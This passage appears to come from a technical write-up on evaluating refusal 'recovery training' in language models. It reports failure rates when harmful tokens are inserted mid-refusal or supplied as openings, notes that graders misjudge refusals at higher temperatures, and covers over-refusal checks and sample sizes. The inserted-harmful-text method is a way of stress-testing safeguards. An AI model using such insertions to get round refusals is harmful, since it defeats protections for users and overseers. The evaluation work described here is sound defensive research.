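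Recovery training can also be less effective when harmful text appears in a different position from the one used in training. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting 25 harmful tokens at a random point in a refusal, instead of at the start of the answer. The failure rate was 18.4%, compared with 3.8% for the kind of opening used in training. Training on random insertions reduced the failure rate for those insertions to 2.7%, but the rate for supplied openings was then 6.5%. These results show that retesting only the trained case can greatly overstate how well the training worked. They don't predict how often users will see failures, because ordinary sampling would rarely produce 25 harmful tokens in the middle of a refusal.

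When a refusal gate returns the greedy refusal, a hundred answers to the same prompt are usually identical, so the developer learns more from new prompts and wordings. It also makes sense to test the model with the gate off, since another host may run it that way.

The grader needs another check because refusals change form as the temperature rises. Under direct sampling, 75.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests had a stock opening at *T* = 1, compared with 51.1% at *T* = 2. A grader that looks only for those openings would count many of the other refusals as failures. After recovery training, the grader may make the opposite error, since an answer can give a dangerous first step and then refuse. A person should read some of these answers to judge whether the part before the refusal is already harmful.

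Finally, the developer should run harmless requests through the same settings, because a model that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. The retest also has to be large enough to detect the improvement. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the failure rate has fallen from one in 400 answers to below one in 4,000 takes 12,000 answers without a failure at each temperature the claim covers.
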